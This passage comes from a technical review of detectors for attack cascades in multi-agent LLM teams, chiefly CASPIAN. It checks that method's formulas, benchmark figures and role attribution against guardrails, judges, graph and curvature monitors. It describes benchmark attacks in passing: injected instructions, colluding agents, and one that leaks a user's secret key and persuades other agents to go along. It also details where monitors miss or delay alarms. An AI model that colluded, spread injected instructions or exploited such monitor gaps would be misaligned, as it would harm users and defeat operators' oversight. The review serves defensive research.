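where p is each channel's share of the influence. H is 0 if one channel carries everything and 1 if all four carry equal shares. CASPIAN's threshold is 0.5. Shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% give 0.58 and pass, while shares of 90%, 10%, 0% and 0% give 0.23 and fail. An attack that travels only through messages can't pass this test, so it has to pass the phase-shift test instead.

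The weak-link test checks whether the graph contains a path strong enough to carry a cascade. A path's strength is the strength of its weakest arrow. CASPIAN finds the strongest path and compares its strength with the average strength of all arrows in the graph, weighted so that stronger arrows count for more.

CASPIAN raises the alarm immediately if the weak-link test and either the phase-shift or the cross-channel test pass at onset. Otherwise it waits for a window of 1/g turns, rounded up and counting the onset turn. In the example, 1/0.45 is about 2.2, so the window is 3 turns. At the end of the window, CASPIAN declares a gradual cascade if the watch condition held in at least half of the turns and at least one turn passed the phase-shift or the cross-channel test. If not, it drops the case and starts again the next time the watch condition holds.

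In the castings case, if the cascade began in turn 3, when the briefing went out, an immediate alarm could stop the purchasing team before it acted. An alarm at the end of the three-turn window would come in turn 5, one turn after an agent had cancelled the backup supplier.

Venkatesh and colleagues take the length of the window from the theory of random walks on networks, where the inverse of the gap limits how long a walk needs to spread evenly. A gap of 0.10 would mean waiting ten turns. CASPIAN treats a small gap as a sign of tight coupling between agents, so the more tightly they are coupled at onset, the longer a gradual cascade takes to confirm. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with random-walk theory, in which a small gap usually means that a network consists of groups with few links between them.

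Whatever its theoretical basis, CASPIAN's adaptive window worked better than fixed ones. With it, CASPIAN caught 79.0% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and flagged 74.3% within five turns. With a fixed window of three turns, it caught 74.1% and flagged 72.1% within five turns. With a fixed window of ten turns, it caught 77.3% and flagged 65.4% within five turns.

### Are the tests as strict as they look?

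The printed formulas allow many more alarms than this description suggests. This follows from simple algebra, though Venkatesh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

The gap equals 1 minus the ratio s₂/s₁, so it narrows by exactly as much as the ratio rises. The phase shift is that rise divided by the earlier ratio. Dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, so a turn that meets the watch condition also passes the phase-shift test whenever the earlier ratio was below 1. This is almost always the case, because the ratio can never exceed 1 and equals 1 only if s₁ and s₂ are identical.

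The weak-link test has a similar problem if a single arrow counts as a path. The strongest path is then the strongest arrow, which is always at least as strong as the weighted average, so the test always passes. Suppose the research agent influences the planner with a strength of 0.5, the planner influences the writer with 0.6, and the writer influences four colleagues with 0.2 each. If each arrow is weighted by its strength, the average is 0.41. The strongest arrow passes at 0.6, and so does the two-arrow path from the research agent to the writer, at 0.5. A path that continues to one of the colleagues has a strength of only 0.2 and fails. Whether the test can rule out a cascade therefore depends on the minimum path length.

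As printed, the rule raises an immediate alarm in almost every turn that meets the watch condition, and changes of any size can meet that condition. Suppose that in a harmless run s₁ is equally likely to rise or fall each turn, and so is the ratio, independently of s₁. If both rise, s₂ must rise too, and so must the energy. The watch condition would then hold in a quarter of all turns, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Real runs are probably less erratic, but the calculation shows that random changes can easily trigger an alarm.

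The waiting rule can also pass automatically, because CASPIAN's algorithm requires the watch condition to hold in only half of the window's turns. If the gap at onset is at least 0.5 but less than 1, the window is two turns long, and the onset turn already meets the condition. The written description would prevent this, because under it the case ends as soon as the condition fails.

The program that Venkatesh and colleagues ran is probably stricter. Removing the weak-link test lowered the share of attacks caught from 79.0% to 71.5% and raised the share flagged within five turns from 74.3% to 74.6%, though removing a test that always passes would change neither figure. Similarly, adding the phase-shift test to a version that already used the gap raised the share flagged within five turns from 67.1% to 71.1%. The reported delay between onset and confirmation averaged 1.5 to 2.7 turns, depending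 on the benchmark and framework. Immediate alarms should have no delay if onset means the first turn on watch.

The rescaling for busy agents fixes the largest singular value of the resulting matrix at 1, however strong the influence is. CASPIAN's algorithm rescales the channels separately before combining them, so s₁ can still rise when several channels carry similar patterns. If it combined the channels first, s₁ could rise only minutely, through a small constant in the denominator, and the watch condition would hardly ever mean anything. With only one channel, s₁ would also be stuck at 1, yet the messages-only version of CASPIAN flagged 60.6% of attacks within five turns. So the program must calculate something slightly different from the printed formulas, and anyone who wants to reproduce CASPIAN would need its source code to find out what.

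### Tests on two collections of attacks

Venkatesh and colleagues took their test cases from two benchmarks. One, *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), has a team of four agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. It contains 100 harmless tasks and 300 attacks, 50 of each of six types. In three types, a malicious instruction comes with the user's request, falsely invokes a superior's authority, or is hidden in a tool's output. In the other three, one agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, several agents collude, or agents with similar jobs contradict each other.

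*ACIArena* (An, Li et al., 2026) contains 1,356 cases in which a malicious instruction is designed to spread from agent to agent. One such instruction tells agents to put the user's secret access key in a comment in the program they are writing, and to persuade the other agents that this improves security. The attacks can enter through an agent's inputs, its profile or the messages between agents.

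Venkatesh and colleagues used all 400 TAMAS scenarios and 327 from ACIArena. The ACIArena scenarios are 69 maths and programming tasks without an attack and 258 combinations of those tasks with injected instructions. In total, 169 scenarios are harmless and 558 are attacks. They ran each scenario once in each of four frameworks, which produced 2,908 recorded runs, or traces. The frameworks were AutoGen; CrewAI, which gives agents roles and tasks; MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; and LLM Debate, in which agents argue about an answer. The agents ran on GPT-5.4.

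Some of these combinations didn't exist in the original benchmarks. Kavathekar and colleagues evaluated TAMAS only in AutoGen and CrewAI, and An and colleagues didn't include CrewAI. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore had to adapt the scenarios for 1,127 of the 2,908 traces (39%), including runs in which a simulated software company handled legal and medical tasks.

The table gives the lowest and highest results in each framework across six groups of attacks, three from each benchmark.

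| Framework | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks flagged within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.918–0.956 | 81.3–88.8% | 75.8–83.1% |
| CrewAI | 0.901–0.951 | 78.2–86.5% | 72.4–79.5% |
| MetaGPT | 0.872–0.907 | 72.3–78.2% | 63.1–69.0% |
| LLM Debate | 0.858–0.894 | 71.8–76.1% | 72.4–79.3% |

Venkatesh and colleagues attribute CASPIAN's better results in AutoGen and CrewAI to those frameworks' more centralised interaction, in which signs of coupling appear quickly. MetaGPT and LLM Debate spread influence over more roles and routes. In the largest group, the 150 coordinated attacks from TAMAS, the difference between frameworks is larger than chance would explain. CASPIAN caught 88.8% of these attacks in AutoGen (95% confidence interval 83.8% to 93.8%) and 74.1% in LLM Debate (67.1% to 81.1%).

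Differences between types of attack are less certain. The smallest group has only 30 attacks per framework, and in LLM Debate the interval for the share caught runs from 55.7% to 87.9%. The grouping is also loose. Venkatesh and colleagues class this smallest group as execution attacks, which spread through tools and memory, but An and colleagues' example of the attack is a fake security alert that tells agents to refuse all of the user's instructions. The intervals for ACIArena may also be too narrow, because the researchers resampled individual traces as if they were independent, although each programming task appears with six different attacks.

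The early detection rates don't match the number of traces. TAMAS contributes 50 execution attacks to each framework, so the share flagged within five turns should be a multiple of 2%, but the reported shares are 81.7%, 78.2%, 68.4% and 74.8%. The total of 2,908 traces allows for only one run of each scenario in each framework, so these shares can't be averages over repeated runs.

The five-turn limit may be generous. In An and colleagues' standard configurations, AutoGen, MetaGPT and LLM Debate stop after at most three turns, so any alarm would count as early. Venkatesh and colleagues show measurements for ten turns after an attack, so they either ran longer conversations or counted turns differently.

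Detection performance also depends on the choice of model. In AutoGen, the AUROC was 0.942 with GPT-5.4, 0.949 with a small DeepSeek model and 0.861 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that less stable interaction between agents makes the structure of a cascade harder to recognise.

### Catching attacks and catching cascades

AUROC and the share of attacks caught count every run with an attack as a positive case, even if the agents ignore the attack and no cascade follows.

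Many attacks in TAMAS fail. With GPT-4o in AutoGen, Kavathekar and colleagues found that colluding agents achieved their goal in only 2% to 6% of cases, depending on how the team was organised. Contradicting agents succeeded in 8% to 20% of cases, and single agents with nonsensical output in 28% to 48%. These three types make up the coordinated group, in which 14% to 25% of attacks succeeded overall. Yet CASPIAN's highest detection rate in AutoGen, 88.8%, is for this group.

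The agents in CASPIAN's tests ran on a newer model and may have given in to attacks more often. Some failed attacks also spread partially. Kavathekar and colleagues describe several collusion runs in which one agent carried out its malicious task and the other did not. But if success rates were anywhere near those in TAMAS, CASPIAN must have flagged many attacks that never took over the team. Flagging these can help an operator who wants to know about every attempt, but it is weaker evidence that CASPIAN recognises cascades.

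All 558 scenarios are also deliberate attacks. None begins with an honest mistake, such as the misread capacity in the castings example, so CASPIAN's response to ordinary errors remains untested.

### Comparison with other detectors

Venkatesh and colleagues compared CASPIAN with four kinds of detector in AutoGen and LLM Debate. Prompt Guard 2, JailGuard and PromptArmor check text for signs of an attack. A perplexity test looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. Language-model judges read part or all of the run. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and GUARDIAN look for unusual agents in a graph of the interactions. The table shows the best of the text filters, the two best judges and all three graph detectors, with 95% confidence intervals for the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

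| Detector | AutoGen: caught | AutoGen: within five turns | LLM Debate: caught | LLM Debate: within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 36.1% (32.1–40.1) | 25.1% | 30.4% (26.6–34.2) | 20.7% |
| Judge, last ten turns | 61.2% (57.2–65.2) | 44.1% | 57.5% (53.4–61.6) | 39.5% |
| Judge, complete record | 71.3% (67.5–75.1) | – | 68.6% (64.7–72.5) | – |
| G-Safeguard | 61.6% (57.6–65.6) | 48.2% | 58.2% (54.1–62.3) | 43.7% |
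| GUARDIAN | 63.2% (59.2–67.2) | 49.8% | 59.8% (55.7–63.9) | 45.2% |
| BlindGuard | 64.5% (60.5–68.5) | 52.1% | 61.2% (57.2–65.2) | 46.8% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% (84.0–89.6) | 79.2% | 84.2% (81.2–87.2) | 75.3% |

The perplexity test did worst, catching 13.2% of attacks in AutoGen and 8.6% in LLM Debate. In both frameworks, CASPIAN caught over 20 percentage points more attacks than BlindGuard, the best of the other methods that can raise an alarm during a run.

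Tests by An and colleagues support the low ranking of message filters. On programming tasks in AutoGen, hijacking attacks succeeded 93% of the time without a defence and 96% with a filter. G-Safeguard reduced their success to 67%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents solved from 58% to 40%. An and colleagues explain that G-Safeguard was built for teams of identical agents that vote on an answer, which is unlike most real systems. The same mismatch may have lowered its score in CASPIAN's comparison.

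CASPIAN's figures for LLM Debate are inconsistent. The comparison gives a detection rate of 84.2% and an AUROC of 0.915, but in the main results for the same framework, none of the six groups of attacks exceeds 76.1% or 0.894. An average can't be higher than the highest group. Pooling the two benchmarks could shift the figures somewhat, because it changes the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but a detection rate eight points above the best group's is implausible. Weighted by the number of attacks, the six groups average 74.1% and 0.878. That average AUROC is close to the 0.875 that Venkatesh and colleagues report for LLM Debate when they compare language models.

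At 74.1%, CASPIAN would still lead BlindGuard, but by 13 points instead of 23. Its lead over the judge that reads the complete record would shrink from 16 points to between 5 and 6, small enough that chance could explain it. That judge, however, can't give a warning while the agents are still running. The AutoGen figures don't have this discrepancy, since their weighted average of 85.6% is close to the 86.8% in the comparison.

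### How often does the alarm go off for nothing?

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a score computed over the whole run, not to the online alarm that an operator would receive. That alarm follows the rules for immediate and gradual cascades, and Venkatesh and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for those rules.

The early detection rates do come from the online alarm, but its false-alarm rate could be far above 5%. The 5% rate is given only for the shares of attacks caught, though the two sets of figures appear side by side.

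For LLM Debate, the online alarm flagged more attacks within five turns than the score caught over the whole run, in all six groups. For message-based attacks in TAMAS, for example, the shares were 79.3% and 76.1%. The simplest explanation is that the online alarm goes off more readily than the 5% threshold allows.

Even for the score, the threshold depends on very few runs. Each framework has 100 harmless traces from TAMAS and 69 from ACIArena, so 5% is five runs in TAMAS and three or four in ACIArena. The harmless TAMAS tasks are ordinary jobs, such as writing an article about AI in healthcare and posting it on LinkedIn and X, so they don't show how often CASPIAN would raise the alarm about a team that is rushing to meet a deadline and converging on a correct plan.

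## Detecting a cascade from message content and unusual agents

Other detectors check the text of messages or look for agents that behave differently from their peers, whereas CASPIAN tracks the pattern of influence. Two proposals from 2026 try to warn of a cascade before anything looks wrong, one by measuring the geometry of the interaction graph and the other by simulating each agent's next conversations.

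### Guardrails and judges

A guardrail classifier takes a piece of text and returns the probability that it contains an attack. The operator sets a threshold, and the guardrail reports or blocks any message that scores above it. The guardrail needs only the messages, usually comes already trained, and checks each message as it arrives.

The threshold must be stricter for longer runs. Suppose a run contains 60 messages and the operator accepts a false alarm in 5% of harmless runs. If errors on different messages are independent, the classifier may flag only about 1 harmless message in 1,170. At such a strict threshold, it misses many borderline attacks, which may partly explain why guardrails did poorly in Venkatesh and colleagues' comparison.

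A classifier that scores messages one by one cannot compare them, but a language-model judge can compare the messages within its window, the stretch of the run that it reads. In the castings example, the supplier's page lists the capacity as 4,000 in turn 1, and an agent cancels the backup supplier in turn 4. A judge that reads the last four turns, including tool outputs, could notice the contradiction then, but one that reads only the last three would no longer have the page. If the planner had not read the memory entry until turn 30, even a ten-turn window would have been too short.

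Longer windows can also delay detection. If an operator saves money by running the judge once every ten turns, an attack may go unexamined for nine turns, and one suspicious turn may be harder to notice among nine ordinary ones. Venkatesh and colleagues' measurements don't show this delay, although they write that larger windows respond more slowly to fast attacks. In AutoGen, the judge flagged 21.5% of attacks within five turns when it read one turn at a time, 33.6% when it read five, and 44.1% when it read ten. The order was the same in LLM Debate.

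A likely explanation is that a judge that runs after every turn doesn't have to wait for its window to fill. Delay then depends more on how often the judge runs than on how much it reads. Even a judge that reads the whole record could run during the episode, on everything recorded so far, though each check would take more compute than the last.

Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so a model acting as a judge can also share the agents' mistakes.

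### Measuring factual errors along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that arise without an attacker. The agents form a chain, and each one receives the original question and all earlier answers, then writes its own answer. The method scores each answer in four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into single factual claims, and fixed rules remove duplicates and fragments.
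2. A program compares each claim with a collection of verified facts and with known patterns of hallucination, such as invented names.
3. A language-model judge estimates whether each claim is correct, unsupported, fabricated, contradictory or inconsistent with the surrounding text.
4. The program averages the results over all claims and combines the two checks into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse.

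The comparison in step 2 uses the formula

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

where s is the claim's similarity to the closest verified fact, ψ is its resemblance to a known pattern of hallucination, and λ sets the weight of that resemblance. With s = 0.8, ψ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the score is 0.45/1.5, or 0.30.

This comparison measures similarity, not truth. "Annual capacity: 40,000" and "Annual capacity: 4,000" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are likely to be close and the false claim would look well supported. The judge in step 3 may not catch the error, because its instructions include the claim and the surrounding text but not the verified fact. The similarity check also counts for at least half of the combined score under the printed weighting formula, unless the penalty for uneven support is very large.

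Jamshidi and colleagues measure the growth of errors by dividing the last agent's score by the first agent's. They call this ratio the amplification factor, and a value above 1 means that errors grew. Errors shrank in their experiments, which used 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains (an amplification factor of 0.84) and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains (a factor of 0.64).

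Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average of all first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches that of all third agents. The models therefore appear to have worked in the same order every time, with the best-scoring model last.

A further test with all six possible orders allows a rough correction for which model comes last. The final score averaged 0.267 when LLaMA came last and 0.332 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it came first, so about 0.09 of the 0.15 improvement seems to come from working with earlier answers, and the rest from ending with LLaMA. Jamshidi and colleagues also report that factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains, which they describe as a drawback of refinement. But accuracy was 0.789 and 0.791 in the two orders that ended with GPT-5.3, so this drop may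 also come mostly from which model was last.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as hallucinations and made 7.3% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the next answer, which lowers the score even though no agent corrected them.

An average error score can hide a cascade. Suppose the first agent makes ten claims, three of them false, and the last agent makes ten claims, one of them false. If each false claim scores 1 and each true claim scores 0, the amplification factor is 0.33. But if the remaining false claim is about the supplier's capacity, the purchasing team still cancels the contract. A monitor based on this method should therefore track each claim separately.

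The falling scores are weak evidence that working teams correct themselves. A later agent can correct a claim about photosynthesis from its own knowledge, whereas no agent in the purchasing team knows the supplier's capacity. A chain has no report writer that sends one claim to six colleagues at once. The method also requires a collection of verified facts, which a team usually lacks for the questions it is trying to answer.

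### Looking for the unusual agent

Graph detectors represent each agent as a node described by its messages, and each route between agents as a link. For every agent, they combine its text with its neighbours' text and calculate how far the result departs from a learned pattern. The three detectors in CASPIAN's comparison differ mainly in how they learn that pattern.

*G-Safeguard* (2025) trains a detector on runs in which the attacked agents are labelled. The paper tests it against attacks through prompts, tools and memory in chain, tree, star and random networks, with five models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The detector also works on larger networks without retraining, because it learns how to combine an agent's features with its neighbours' and doesn't need a separate rule for each position. Its weakness is that it needs labels, which an operator doesn't have for a new kind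 of attack and rarely has for errors not caused by an attack.

BlindGuard is designed to detect unknown attacks. It learns only from harmless runs, which it distorts to create anomalies. GUARDIAN also needs no labelled attacks. It represents a run as a series of graphs, one for each round, and learns to compress and reconstruct them. It then flags the agents and links it reconstructs poorly as suspicious.

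In Venkatesh and colleagues' comparison, training on labelled attacks gave *G-Safeguard* no advantage over the other two methods, but it was built for a different kind of agent team than the comparison used.

An unusual agent is easiest to find early in a cascade. Suppose a detector gives each of the nine agents in the castings example a 1 if it carries the false figure and a 0 if not, then measures how far each agent is from the average of the other eight. In turn 1, only the research agent carries the figure, so its distance is 1 and every other agent's is 1/8. By turn 4, seven agents carry it. Each carrier's distance is now 1/4, and the other two agents' is 7/8. The detector would now flag those two, including the colleague who correctly rejected the figure after checking the supplier's page.

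Learning from harmless runs reduces this problem, because the detector compares agents with past behaviour as well as the current majority. But past behaviour barely helps it choose between the false figure and the true one, because both look equally ordinary. Venkatesh and colleagues also criticise graph detectors for relying largely on a single channel.

### Measuring the curvature of the graph

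Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic–Geometric Co-evolution*, propose to detect trouble from the shape of the graph around each link. They use Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the distance between two agents with the distance between their neighbours:

κ = 1 − W/d

Here d is the number of steps between the two agents. If each agent spreads one unit of sand over its neighbours, W is the least average distance that one agent's sand must travel to match the other's arrangement.

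Suppose four agents all exchange messages with each other, and all links are equally strong. Agent A's sand is split equally among its neighbours B, C and D, and agent B's among A, C and D. To turn A's arrangement into B's, the sand on C and D can stay, and the third on B must move one step to A. W is therefore 1/3, and the curvature of the link between A and B is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Positive curvature means that the two agents share many neighbours, as in a close team or an echo chamber.

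Suppose the only link between two teams runs from a planner to a writer, each of whom has two other teammates. The planner's sand lies on its two teammates and the writer, and the writer's sand lies on its own two teammates and the planner. Rearranging the planner's sand to match the writer's with the least total movement takes one third of it three steps across the link and the other two thirds one step each. W is therefore 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. Negative curvature marks a bottleneck, where one agent's error can pass into a new group.

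In Luo and colleagues' system, the strength of a link depends on how similar the agents' messages are. The formula, as printed, compares the sender's current message with the receiver's previous one, which reverses the link's direction. If a writer agent copies what a planner agent wrote a turn earlier, the formula produces a strong link from writer to planner instead of from planner to writer.

The system learns from harmless runs to predict the next messages and curvatures, and raises an alarm when its combined prediction error is unusually large. It needs both predictions because close, productive teamwork also produces high curvature. In harmless periods of this kind, curvature alone raised false alarms 32% of the time, compared with 7% for the combined system.

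Luo and colleagues generated about 2,000 harmless and 2,000 risky runs with 12 to 15 agents each. Some risky runs contained an attack, and others contained only ordinary difficulties such as delays and limited memory. Lead time is the number of rounds between the alarm and the first explicit violation in the text.

| Method | AUROC, attacks | AUROC, ordinary failures | Lead time, attacks | Lead time, ordinary failures |
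|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Graph network without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Text and curvature combined | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

The AUROC figures are good evidence that the combination separates these harmless and risky runs better than either part alone. The lead times are harder to trust, because Luo and colleagues ignore alarms from before the attack. If an attack begins in turn 5 and the first visible violation comes in turn 17, a monitor that raises an alarm every turn would get the maximum lead time of 12 turns.

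A fair comparison would give every method the same false-alarm rate per run, but Luo and colleagues don't report that rate. If the 7% rate applied independently to ten periods in a run, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 52%. The true chance is probably lower, since the 7% comes from periods they chose to be difficult.

The alarm's average lead of 10.2 rounds in the main test also fits poorly with their closer analysis of three types of failure, where the curvature began to change only four to seven rounds before the first violation. Other types of failure may develop more slowly, or the text predictions may have triggered the alarm before the curvature changed, but some of these early alarms may also have been luck.

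The design of the attacks also favours early warnings, because Luo and colleagues deliberately kept explicit violations out of the early stages. Even so, the text-only method gave 5.8 rounds of warning, so curvature added at most 4.4 rounds. Luo and colleagues write that the runs with ordinary failures contained no semantic violations, so the lead time has no clear meaning for those runs.

The claim that curvature gives several turns' warning is therefore plausible but unproven. All the runs were synthetic, so an operator would need to measure lead times and false alarms together on real traffic before relying on the warning.

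### Simulating an agent's next conversations

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, try to find infected agents before they pass anything on. They study networks in which agents talk in random pairs and show each other images from their albums. An attacker plants an image that agents repeatedly choose and that makes them behave harmfully. Each agent that sees the image stores it and can show it to others.

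They describe the spread with a simple epidemic model:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + ½ a pₜ(1 − pₜ) − b pₜ

Here pₜ is the infected share of agents in round t, a is the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy partner, and b is the chance that an infected agent recovers. The factor of ½ is there because only the agent asking the question in each pair passes on an image. If a is 0.8, b is 0.1 and 4 of 128 agents start out infected, the share rises from 3.1% to 4.0% in the first round and eventually levels off at 1 − 2b/a, or 75%. The infection dies out if b is greater than a/2, which is 0.4 in this example. A defence can therefore end the infection by curing agents quickly enough, even if it can't prevent every transmission.

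In this defence, each agent privately simulates only its own next conversations, playing several characters with different personalities. A healthy agent should choose different images and give different answers as the characters change, while an infected agent keeps choosing the planted image and giving similar answers.

Ma and colleagues measure the variety of images by entropy, which is 1.04 nats if four simulated conversations use images A, B, C and A, and 0 if all four use image A. They measure the variety of the text by the similarity of its embeddings. They classify an agent as infected if both values fall below thresholds taken from harmless runs. The method needs no other training.

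The default setting uses four characters, which form only two conversations. According to the printed formula, the entropy can then only be 0 if the images match or 0.69 if they don't. A healthy agent that picked at random from an album of ten images would produce a match one time in ten. This is fairly close to the measured rate, as the image test alone flagged 12.3% of healthy agents. The text test alone flagged 7.5%, and requiring both tests to flag an agent reduced the rate to 6.8%.

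If an agent's simulated answers have just changed sharply, the defence deletes the newest image and chat entry. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each half until it has narrowed down the suspicious images. In a test with 1,000 agents, the defence removed 97.7% of the planted images but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

With the defence, at most 5.47% of the 128 agents were ever infected in any setting, compared with all of them without it. In most settings the figure was 0%, because the defence removed the planted images before the first conversation. These results show that the defence can clean up agents before they start working together, but they are little evidence of how it would handle an image that arrives halfway through a run.

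In separate detection tests with 800 agents, the method caught 88% to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy ones. Ma and colleagues write that 70% of the agents were infected, but their precision and accuracy figures fit 30%. Infections are much rarer at the start of an outbreak, when false alarms can outnumber infected agents. With 4 infected agents among 128, a 6% false-alarm rate would flag about seven healthy agents in each round.

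Ma and colleagues tested the method only on spread through images. It may not carry over to false claims, because lack of variety is a warning sign only where healthy agents should give varied answers. An agent will give every character the same number whether it wrongly believes the supplier can make 40,000 castings or correctly believes it can make 4,000.

### Choosing a detector

The choice of method depends first on what the operator can record and whether examples of harmless or malicious runs exist. The table includes CASPIAN for comparison. "Online" means the method can raise an alarm while the agents are working.

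| Method | Access needed | Training data | Online or afterwards | Names roles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail classifier | Individual messages | Usually comes trained | Online | No |
| Judge with a window | Recent turns, ideally with tool outputs | None | Online | No |
| Judge with the complete record | The whole run | None | Afterwards, as tested | No |
| Claim scoring (*Hallucination Cascade*) | Every agent's answer and a set of verified facts | Labelled claims to calibrate the score | Either | No, but shows where errors grow |
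| *G-Safeguard* | Messages and links between agents | Labelled attacks | Online | No, flags suspicious agents |
| BlindGuard | Messages and links between agents | Harmless runs | Online | No, flags suspicious agents |
| GUARDIAN | Messages and links, round by round | No labelled attacks | Online | No, flags suspicious agents and links |
| Curvature monitoring | Messages and links, round by round | Harmless runs | Online | Suggests an origin |
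| Simulated conversations | Each agent's chat history and images, and the ability to run the agent privately | Harmless runs to set thresholds | Online, before each conversation | No, flags infected agents |
| CASPIAN | Messages, memory, tools and execution behaviour | None | Online | Origin, bridge and amplifier |

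## Naming the origin, the bridge and the amplifier

An operator who receives an alarm still has to find out which agents to examine. When CASPIAN flags a cascade, it uses its stored influence matrices to select an origin, a bridge and an amplifier, without rerunning the agents or calling another language model. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand, but a six-agent example shows that they can select the wrong agents even when every arrow in the graph is correct.

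### CASPIAN's formulas

An agent's outflow is the total strength of its outgoing arrows in a turn, and its inflow is the total strength of its incoming arrows. For each role, CASPIAN picks the agent i with the highest score:

Origin: Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ(t₁)

Amplifier: Σₜ ( Σⱼ ãᵢⱼ(t) / Σₖ ãₖᵢ(t) )

Bridge: Σₜ ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(t) × Σₖ aₖᵢ(t) )

Here aᵢⱼ(t) is the strength of the arrow from agent i to agent j in turn t, and ãᵢⱼ(t) is its strength after the rescaling for busy agents. The onset turn is t₁, and the sums over t run from t₁ to the turn when CASPIAN confirms the cascade. The origin is the agent with the largest outflow at onset. For the amplifier, CASPIAN divides outflow by inflow in each turn and adds up the results. For the bridge, it multiplies outflow by inflow in each turn and adds up the products.

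The ratio of what an agent sends out to what it takes in is high for agents that send much more than they receive, while the product of the two is high for agents with heavy traffic in both directions. For example, an agent that takes in 0.5 and sends out 2 has a ratio of 4 and a product of 1, while one that takes in 1.5 and sends out 1.5 has a ratio of 1 and a product of 2.25. Venkatesh and colleagues use the original strengths to identify the bridge because rescaling weakens the arrows next to hubs, the agents with the most connections.

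### What counts as a correct answer

The table compares each formula with the rule that Venkatesh and colleagues used to assign the correct agent from the attack descriptions and logs.

| Role | Agent that CASPIAN picks | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Largest outflow at onset | The agent that received the malicious instruction, memory entry or tool output |
| Bridge | Largest sum of outflow × inflow | The first agent other than the origin that carried the content across a boundary between roles, groups or channels |
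| Amplifier | Largest sum of outflow ÷ inflow | The agent whose output the most later agents reused |

The formulas measure amounts of influence, but the correct answers depend on particular events. The correct origin can receive a planted instruction and pass it on in a single message, which gives it little outflow. The correct bridge is the first agent to cross a boundary, but the bridge formula ignores order. The correct amplifier is the agent with the most reusers, but an agent with only one reader can have a high ratio. The formulas also count all influence between agents, including influence from ordinary work unrelated to the false claim.

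The definition of the bridge also has a weakness. In a team where every agent has a different job, the first agent to pass the content on after the origin nearly always crosses a boundary between roles, so the bridge is just the second carrier. Suppose the research agent in the castings example had first told a fact-checker on its own team, and the fact-checker had told the planner, who then told the purchasing team. The fact-checker would count as the bridge, but an operator who wants to close the route between the teams needs to know about the planner.

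### A six-agent example

Suppose agent O receives a false claim and passes it to B. One turn later, B passes it to M, and M passes it to X, Y and Z. O and B belong to one team, and the other four agents belong to another. O is the origin because it has the claim first, and B is the bridge because it passes the claim to the other team. M is the amplifier because three agents reuse its output, while only one agent reuses O's and only one reuses B's.

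Every agent has an arrow to every other. At onset, the arrow from O to B has a strength of 0.9, and all other arrows have a strength of 0.1, which represents ordinary background influence. One turn later, the arrow from B to M has risen to 0.8 and M's arrows to X, Y and Z have risen to 0.7 each. The other arrows are unchanged. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all influence travels through one channel and that CASPIAN confirms the cascade in the later turn.

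O's outgoing arrows at onset add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3, and so do B's incoming arrows. The rescaled arrow from O to B is therefore 0.9 / √(1.3 × 1.3) = 0.69. O's other four arrows become 0.1 / √(1.3 × 0.5) = 0.124 each, so O's rescaled outflow is 1.19. The same calculation for all agents and both turns gives these scores:

| Agent | Origin score | Amplifier score | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|
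| O (true origin) | **1.19** | **2.43** | 1.30 |
| B (true bridge) | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| M (true amplifier) | 0.92 | 2.30 | **3.01** |
| X, Y and Z, each | 0.92 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

CASPIAN correctly names O as the origin. But it also names O as the amplifier and M as the bridge, and gives B no role.

O's amplifier score is 1.19/1.00 for the onset turn plus 1.02/0.82 for the later one, or 2.43. M's is 0.92/0.92 + 1.47/1.13 = 2.30. The bridge scores, which use the original strengths, are 0.5 × 0.5 + 2.3 × 1.2 = 3.01 for M and 0.5 × 1.3 + 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.21 for B.

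### Why sources and hubs attract the wrong labels

An origin gets its false claim from a web page, a user or a file, so it often receives little influence from other agents. CASPIAN's amplifier score divides by that small inflow, so the origin can score high even if only one agent reads its output. If no other agent influenced O, only a tiny constant in the denominator would keep its score finite. Rescaling reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With the original strengths, O would score 5.20 and M would score 2.92.

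The onset turn also favours O, because M hasn't done anything yet. In the later turn alone, M's ratio is slightly higher than O's, at 1.30 against 1.24. If that turn repeated unchanged, M would overtake O after four such turns, or five turns counting the onset. The delay between onset and confirmation averages only 1.5 to 2.7 turns, so many windows are probably too short for the true amplifier to catch up.

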